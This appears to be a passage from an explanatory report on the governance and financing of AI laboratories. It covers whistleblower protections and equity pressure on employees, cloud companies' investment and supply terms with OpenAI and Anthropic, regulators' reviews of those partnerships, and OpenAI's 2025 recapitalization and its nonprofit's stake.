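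The letter asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to stop retaliating by interfering with vested economic benefits. That would cover excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling the benefits. The letter also asked for an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. Its most controversial request was that companies not punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. An employee would have to judge for herself whether those channels had failed, and she could not undo a mistaken disclosure.

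The next month *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators, partly by making them give up whistleblower awards and seek the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

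The 2024 release supports part of each side's account. It expressly let former employees give information to federal and state agencies, but it required them to waive any award from a resulting case. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If a report led to a $20 million penalty, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, as much as many employees had in equity. Without the award, someone with $2 million of units would risk all of that money with no prospect of a payment.

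### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law with protections written for AI whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

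*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who trains models and notices that colleagues skipped a safety test may not qualify, because managing risk is not her job. Older California law protects her if she reports something she reasonably believes is illegal, but not if the danger is lawful.

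Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would go further. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged lawmakers to expand the proposals before them. It cites the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The danger she raised would probably not count as catastrophic under SB 53.

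British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed changes to non-disclosure agreements in November 2026. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, asked him to ban the agreements outright, including those already signed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). She argued that the public was relying on people "silenced by contract" to warn it about the industry's most dangerous product.

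| Law or proposal | Whom and what it protects | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC whistleblower rules | Anyone who reports a possible breach of securities law to the SEC | Dangers that do not involve misleading investors |
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Most other staff, smaller harms and disclosures to the press |
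| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers to their employer, regulators or Congress, even if no law was broken | Disclosures to the press |
| UK changes (proposed) | Victims of crime or workplace harassment who signed non-disclosure agreements | AI safety concerns |

A ban on retaliation can stop a company from canceling a whistleblower's shares, but they may still lose value, along with everyone else's, if she persuades people that the company's model is dangerous.

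### Do stock options keep employees quiet?

*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) looked for this effect in the stock options that American companies accused of misreporting their finances gave to employees below the top executives. While they were misreporting, these companies granted more of these options than comparable companies did. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

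The study's proposed explanation is that options give ordinary employees a reason to keep quiet, since news of an accounting fraud can easily make the options worthless. Managers with something to hide may grant them for that purpose. However, the results are correlations. A company whose accounts inflate its share price may grant options because staff are eager to have them, and employees at a fast-growing company may complain less for other reasons. The study also could not include undiscovered misreporting.

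Some of the reasoning applies more strongly to private AI companies. Employees of a listed company can exercise vested options and sell the shares before they report a fraud, while an OpenAI employee in 2024 needed the company's permission to sell. AI staff may also have far more money at stake.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Misreporting is illegal, an investigator can check the accounts, and the SEC may pay for the information. A warning that a future model might be dangerous usually concerns lawful conduct and rests on a disputed forecast, so an employee may stay silent because she is unsure rather than because of her shares. Investors may also ignore her warning, in which case she loses little by speaking. And many people join AI safety teams because they care about the risks, a motive that is less common among people who join accounting departments.

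Some former employees have spoken against their own financial interest. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until the company had listed and a lock-up had ended. The next morning he publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He was criticizing the companies' valuations, not their safety, and was starting a business that would sell data to these companies.

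Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that year over the dangers of AI, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," although he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would lead it to cut corners. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, but it was also easier for him than for a colleague with four years of vested stock. Employees who keep quiet to protect their shares seldom tell reporters that they are doing so.

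## Cloud companies as investors and suppliers, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI had power over its former employees because they needed its consent to sell their units. A cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet, can have similar power over an AI laboratory that needs its computers. Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), but none of that stock carried a vote. Microsoft never had the right to appoint a voting director at OpenAI. All three companies still had other ways to influence the laboratories.

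### Influence without votes

Much of the evidence comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. The staff read confidential documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They had to protect trade secrets, so they often attributed a contract term to "at least one" partnership without saying which.

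Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, so their supplier can affect how fast a laboratory works. An exclusive contract strengthens the supplier's position because the laboratory cannot use another supplier. At least one partnership also required the laboratory to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good as those it sold directly, and the laboratory could not release a new model on its own before launching it there.

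A license to the laboratory's technology makes the investor less dependent on the laboratory. Satya Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work itself. A revenue share gives the investor a portion of sales even when the laboratory makes a loss.

Some investors also had consultation rights. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the laboratory, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. One investor saw weekly revenue figures. The FTC staff found that companies varied in how much they used these rights.

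Investors can also pay in stages. Suppose a laboratory will receive another $10 billion once its annual revenue reaches $50 billion, and its safety staff ask for a delay that would leave this year's revenue at $48 billion. The delay would cost the laboratory $2 billion in sales and postpone the $10 billion, giving it a financial reason to refuse even without pressure from the investor.

### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

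Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, under an agreement that also made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI and said in 2020 that the machine was one of the five largest publicly known. By late 2024, Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI.

The news site Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that year, and that a large part of the investment was computing on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, rather than cash. OpenAI was still waiting for most of its largest investment when its board fired Sam Altman that month.

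Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's commercial rights would cover only earlier technology. This gave the board a way to keep the most powerful systems from OpenAI's largest investor. But The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. If so, the exclusion would have protected the mission only once OpenAI could make enormous profits.

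The clause also gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, or $4 billion a year if sales were $20 billion. If declaring AGI ended those payments, OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to object.

The companies rewrote these terms in October 2025, when Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for a stake of about 27%, and again in April 2026.

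| | Original terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | Microsoft is the exclusive provider | OpenAI may buy elsewhere but commits $250 billion to Azure | OpenAI may also sell its products through any cloud |
| Microsoft's license | Excludes AGI | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Apply only to technology before AGI | Continue until experts verify AGI | Continue to 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI builds |
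| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm OpenAI's claim | No effect on the payments |

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for judging it. Two months later they made the payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress," which Willison (2026) took to mean that the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI became free to use other clouds, but its nonprofit lost a right, held since the early agreements, to withhold technology. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft would now profit mainly as a shareholder, which ties its returns more closely to OpenAI's valuation.

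Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board mattered less than these contracts. Microsoft gained the seat after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information and that there would be regular meetings with stakeholders.

### Amazon's and Google's terms with Anthropic

By the end of 2024 Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google had committed about $2.55 billion. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's, according to press reports that the FTC staff collected.

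Part of the money came as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at an agreed price. The lender has a claim ahead of the stockholders if the company fails and can take the shares if it succeeds. Amazon's notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At Anthropic's listing price of $83, each dollar lent at the lower conversion price could be converted into about $40 of stock. By comparison, the early cap on Microsoft's OpenAI investment would have limited its return to roughly seven times its money.

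Amazon converted only some of its notes. It cannot convert the rest while its stake exceeds 12% unless it waives that limit, which it chose not to do for the listing. Full conversion would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes while Amazon holds them, but an unrelated buyer would generally receive voting shares, according to Anthropic's *S-1*. If Amazon sold a large stake, the sale could therefore change the balance of votes.

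In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met milestones (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts filed with Anthropic's S-1 let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, while Amazon's further payments depend on computing capacity. Anthropic removed the targets from the public copies, so outsiders cannot calculate how much funding it would lose if a model were delayed.

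| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invested by the listing | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Stake after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it owes Microsoft at least another $44.9 billion, but it pays the three companies only as they deliver the computing.

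The cloud companies also sell Claude. Their marketplaces brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the companies keep a fee on each sale, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also its competitors, could learn its prices and might put their own computing needs first. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, said the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

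### Chipmakers buy in

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of nonvoting stock alongside the listing, at the price the public paid. Google and the chip designer Nvidia each bought $10 billion. The others were Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. The purchases depended on the listing going through, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

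Google's $10 billion purchase partly replaced money it might have provided anyway. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the purchase reduced Google's remaining conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic no longer had to meet milestones to get the other $10 billion, so the purchase removed some of the pressure that staged payments create.

Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock, leases computing equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to cover the rent. Anthropic doesn't receive the loan in cash, but can defer a quarter's rent by giving Broadcom a note that accrues interest at 9% a year, or 13% during a breach of the agreement. At 9%, compounded quarterly, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.3 billion after three years. Broadcom can therefore be Anthropic's shareholder, lender and lessor at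 once, with an interest as lender in Anthropic staying solvent and as lessor in it needing more equipment.

### Following one dollar

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a laboratory. The laboratory spends 20 cents on salaries and 80 cents on the cloud company's services, which cost the cloud company 50 cents to provide. Outside investors later buy new shares at twice the price the cloud company paid.

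| Step | Cloud company | Laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | Pays $1 and receives shares | Has $1 in cash but no new revenue |
| Computing | Records 80 cents in sales and 50 cents in costs | Records an expense of 80 cents |
| New share price | Records a $1 gain | Can raise more money for each share it sells |

The cloud company has now reported 30 cents of operating profit and a $1 gain, although the laboratory may not yet have sold anything to a customer. Its net spending is only 70 cents. The sales were for real computing work, but they are poor evidence of demand because the cloud company supplied the money for them. If the laboratory fails, the cloud company loses the value of its shares but keeps the data center. One company in the FTC study wrote internally that it could use the equipment itself or sell the capacity to others if its partner defaulted.

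A higher share price can produce large gains on paper. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. The same rise worsened Anthropic's reported results, because it increased the value of the notes Anthropic owed. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year to this increase, and adds that its cash flow was positive. The value of the notes is itself uncertain. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon's and Anthropic's figures for the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

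The circular share of Anthropic's spending has changed over time. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors' money must have paid for at least half. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts these costs a year later at 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in total, while Anthropic must pay them at least $231 billion. Even if all of that investment went back to them, it would cover only 22% of what Anthropic owes, and customers or other investors would have to provide the rest.

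Anthropic still depends on its suppliers after the circular money has run out. If it paid the two minimums in equal monthly amounts, it would owe about $2.3 billion a month. Postponing a new model for three months would not reduce those payments. Kahn (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time. Anthropic has room to be cautious because the roughly $117 billion it kept from the listing and the suppliers' purchase would cover the payments for about four years. But Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments to all suppliers at around $800 billion, which it can meet only if sales grow a great deal.

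Its suppliers have built data centers expecting those payments, so a fall in demand would hurt them too. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that people who own no AI stocks would also bear some of the risk of a downturn.

### What the regulators decided

In January 2024, the FTC ordered the five companies to provide information, and it published the staff report a year later. According to the FTC, its commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report, although the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

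The staff identified three possible harms to competition. Cloud companies might limit the computing or talent available to other laboratories, their partners might find it hard to switch suppliers, and the cloud companies might learn things about the technology that their competitors could not. Some internal documents support the last concern. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's output, and another company described engineers working inside the partner as the main way to transfer knowledge.

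The staff did not decide whether anyone had broken the law, and the report forced no changes. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could review a partnership only if the businesses were large enough in Britain and the partnership counted as a merger, which requires one company to have at least "material influence" over the other's commercial policy.

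| Partnership | CMA decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | It was a merger but did not threaten a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
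| Microsoft and OpenAI | No jurisdiction, March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control |

The Microsoft decision is the most relevant to voting power. The CMA accepted that an investor without a voting director could have material influence over OpenAI, and closed the case because that influence had not become control. The Amazon decision was based on size, so it is not evidence that Amazon lacked influence. Neither regulator examined whether the partnerships made the laboratories less faithful to their missions, which is outside the scope of competition law.

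### How Microsoft absorbed Inflection without buying it

Reid Hoffman co-founded the AI company Inflection, a public benefit corporation, in 2022 while he was still on OpenAI's board. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had earlier co-founded DeepMind. The company made a chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to head its consumer AI business, along with his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft also reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. Hoffman, also a Microsoft director, said that all of Inflection's investors would do well from the agreement. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and shifted to selling AI to businesses.

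Because Microsoft bought no controlling stake, Inflection's directors still had to balance profit against its public benefit. But most of the people who had built its models now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no such duty, which also had the right to use those models. The *New York Times*, quoted by FTC staff, described such deals as "effectively swallowing the start-up and its main assets." Amazon made a similar deal with the startup Adept in June 2024, and Google with Character.AI that August.

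A mission guardian's one clear chance to stop the Inflection deal would have been to block the license to the company's technology, since it could not have stopped the staff from resigning. At OpenAI in November 2023, Microsoft already had a license and needed only to hire the staff. A guardian that wants to prevent an investor from getting both the technology and the staff has to examine licenses years before any dispute, when they look like ordinary commercial terms.

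Inflection had no mission guardian and its directors agreed to the deal, so its case doesn't show what happens when directors resist. The company was also small and had fallen well behind ChatGPT in users. Hiring away most of Anthropic's staff in late 2026 would be far more expensive, because the buyer would have to compensate them for the shares they gave up.

### Are competing suppliers better than a venture-controlled board?

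An AI laboratory has some reason to prefer suppliers to venture investors as its main backers. A board that venture firms control can dismiss the chief executive or order a product release. Amazon holds nonvoting shares in Anthropic, so it can do neither. If Amazon demanded something unreasonable, Anthropic could shift some of its computing work to Google.

Anthropic has bought computing from enough suppliers to make that possible. In its May 2026 funding statement, available on the website of its investor GIC, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's data centers. It also sold Claude through the three largest clouds. However, Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner, and no competitor is likely to have five spare gigawatts on short notice.

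OpenAI's experience also suggests that a laboratory can regain some freedom. It depended on one supplier for years, then planned to buy two gigawatts of Amazon's chips while Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but never sued, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). By then OpenAI was valuable enough that Amazon wanted a stake and Microsoft had much to lose from a dispute. A smaller laboratory would have had less bargaining power.

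Competition between suppliers helps a laboratory most when the suppliers want different things. Amazon and Google each want Anthropic to use their own chips, so Anthropic can use one company's offer to negotiate better prices or access from the other. But both benefit if Anthropic buys more computing and sells more AI, so neither has much commercial reason to offer better terms to a laboratory that wants to slow down. Each new supplier may also require its own minimum payment. A director appointed by a venture investor owes duties to the company and, if it is a public benefit corporation, must consider the people it affects, while a supplier can insist on payment without considering them.

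## OpenAI's investors obtain ordinary shares, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's investors had no formal way to overrule its nonprofit board. Within a year they had begun attaching conditions to new investments. If OpenAI did not replace investors' capped claims on its profits with ordinary stock by a set date, some investors could ask for their money back and others could invest less than they had promised. OpenAI completed the exchange, which it called a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025.

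### Funding with a deadline

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. According to press reports at the time, the investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit company without profit caps within two years. OpenAI had told its early investors that it might never pay them anything, but it would have to repay this debt regardless of what its directors thought the mission required.

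SoftBank led a much larger round in March 2025. The investors would pay $10 billion at first and another $30 billion by the end of the year, but SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by then.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | If OpenAI did not restructure | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | The investment would become debt | October 2026 |
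| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | The total could fall to $20 billion | December 31, 2025 |

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, cited these terms as a reason to restructure. It said that many potential investors had declined because OpenAI could not offer them conventional shares, and that the investments OpenAI did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes." But OpenAI had itself agreed to those conditions. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, doubts that OpenAI needed to restructure to keep raising money, and thinks the deadlines helped the company argue that it did. He quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who thought a cap on returns of 100 times the investment was too high to deter investors.

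The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but points out that OpenAI could have sold them such shares without removing the caps on earlier investments.

The threat of repayment was also weaker than it looked, because few investors would have wanted a refund. By October 2025 OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so the $6.6 billion investment from a year earlier was worth about $21 billion, ignoring dilution. SoftBank still had $22.5 billion to pay, which at the agreed price would buy shares worth about $37.5 billion. However, investors were paying those prices because they assumed OpenAI would restructure. If it had missed the deadline, they could have threatened to withhold money to get better terms.

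### The December 2024 plan and its opponents

In September 2024 news broke that Sam Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control and take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the plan OpenAI published on December 27, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own some of the PBC's stock but have no more power over it than any other minority shareholder.

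Former employees, lawyers and nonprofit leaders objected in April 2025. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. On this view, paying the nonprofit more would not have made the plan acceptable. A separate group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit, former employees called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard."

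OpenAI replied that many of its most powerful critics stood to profit if it faltered. Musk did own a competitor, and Todor Markov, who gave evidence about the exit agreements, had joined another. Their interests are a reason to check their factual claims, but not a rebuttal of the legal argument.

The two state attorneys general had the power to act on these objections. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Jennings had started her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to advise her on the nonprofit's financial interests.

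### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer four days later. Musk's lawyers had told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its conversion, so he may not have expected to buy the assets.

The bid still made it harder to justify giving the nonprofit a small stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the *Financial Times* had reported in January that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion. Charity directors are supposed to get a fair price for what they give up, and OpenAI's directors now had an offer of more than three times that amount for much the same assets. But the offer came from a hostile competitor who might have overbid to take control or cause trouble, so it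 was not a neutral estimate of the assets' value.

The bid may also have helped the nonprofit keep its power. Later in February the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover. Founders often use such rights to entrench themselves. Not For Private Gain notes that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the business, the nonprofit's voting rights would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

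### From the reversal to the closing

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice says this followed prompting by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI would still remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Obsolete finds this explanation incomplete, because the caps would limit returns only if OpenAI did extremely well, and investors had little reason to want them removed unless they now thought this was possible.

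In September OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the restructuring, agreed to it in return for stock and new commercial terms. OpenAI had some bargaining power in California. Its executives had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave the state if it could not restructure as it wanted, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not make such a threat. Bonta's first condition was that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California.

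California and Delaware agreed not to object in the last week of October, and OpenAI's directors approved the terms unanimously.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's power | Managed the for-profit company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | In none | In safety and security decisions |
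| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in stock | 26% of the stock and a warrant |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

### Who owns OpenAI

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft was previously entitled to roughly 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, so it accepted a smaller share in exchange for removing the cap on its profits. Altman reportedly received no stock.

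OpenAI says all these holders own "the same type of traditional stock," but its charter authorizes about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock in several series, as Donovan notes in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. If that stock carries the usual liquidation preference and the company is sold at a low price, the Foundation could receive a smaller share of the proceeds than its ownership percentage.

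OpenAI has since sold more stock, raising $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In November, investors reportedly paid another $11 billion in a round that could reach $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI has not published its shareholders' updated stakes, so the estimates below assume that it received all the money in both rounds, that each valuation includes the new money, and that it issued no other shares.

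| Holder | October 2025 | After March 2026 | After November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% ($130 billion) | 22.3% ($190 billion) | 21.9% ($274 billion) |
| Microsoft's original stake | 27% ($135 billion) | 23.1% ($197 billion) | 22.8% ($285 billion) |
| Original stakes of staff and other investors | 47% ($235 billion) | 40.3% ($343 billion) | 39.6% ($495 billion) |
| Stock sold in 2026 | None | 14.3% ($122 billion) | 15.7% ($196 billion) |

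Microsoft also bought stock in the March round, so its total stake is somewhat larger than the table shows. Amazon and Nvidia took part too. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes such investments as hedges, since a technology company whose own models lose to OpenAI's will still profit as a shareholder.

The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI has fallen, but its stock has more than doubled in value. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity, which could reduce the Foundation's stake further. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not specified whether it would issue new shares or hand over existing ones. If all the shares came from the Foundation, it would lose about $62 billion and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

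### How the warrant works

A warrant is a right to receive shares later on agreed terms. The Foundation's warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times its 2025 level when the warrant expires in 2040. The higher the price, the more stock the Foundation receives. OpenAI has not disclosed the formula.

Suppose a share cost $100 in October 2025 and the warrant lets the Foundation buy one billion shares at $1,000. If the price in 2040 is $900, the warrant is worthless. If it is $1,500, the Foundation gains $500 on each share, or $500 billion in total, which OpenAI could pay by giving the Foundation about 333 million new shares.

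At exactly $1,000, this warrant would pay nothing. But The Information reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion, ten times the 2025 figure. If so, the real warrant probably lets the Foundation buy shares at a price well below the milestone. A small rise in the share price just before the deadline could then earn the Foundation a huge sum.

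The Foundation's tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are probably the warrant, since OpenAI did not count them in the Foundation's 26% stake. The $26.8 billion therefore gives some idea of what the warrant was worth at the start.

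Selling new stock adds to a company's value without making each share worth more, so its valuation can rise faster than its share price. OpenAI's valuation has risen 2.5 times since the closing, but on the assumptions above its share price has slightly more than doubled. The share price would have to grow by about 12% a year until 2040 for the warrant to pay out.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The table compares the nonprofit's old claim to all profits above the caps with its new shares and warrant, for three possible values of OpenAI in 2040. The figures for the old claim use Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled $272 billion and the assumption that the nonprofit also owned 2% of the capped claims. The figures for the new shares and warrant are based on the assumptions that the nonprofit keeps its full 26% and that the warrant pays $500 billion at the highest value and nothing at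 the other two.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share under the new terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250 billion | $5 billion | $65 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $983 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms only if OpenAI turns out to be worth less than about $360 billion. Investors already valued it at $500 billion when the nonprofit made the exchange. If the only possible outcomes were valuations of $250 billion and $5 trillion, the old claim would have been worth more on average as long as the $5 trillion outcome had more than a 2% chance.

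Zvi calls the recapitalization potentially the largest theft in human history and estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion. According to Obsolete, he thinks the nonprofit's control of the company should alone have entitled it to 20% to 40% of the stock. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI might be one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history from the public's point of view.

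These criticisms depend on the caps staying fixed. If the reported increases of 20% a year from 2025 applied to every investor, caps of $272 billion would reach about $4.2 trillion by 2040. The nonprofit would then have received about $900 billion of a $5 trillion company, half the amount in the table. OpenAI has never published the caps in full, so outsiders cannot tell which calculation is more accurate.

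Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, makes a different case for the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He writes that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Previously it was last in line for profits that OpenAI might not make for many years, and it began 2025 with about $14 million. The Foundation has since committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. A charity that expects AGI within a few years can reasonably prefer $130 billion of stock now to a larger but uncertain claim later.

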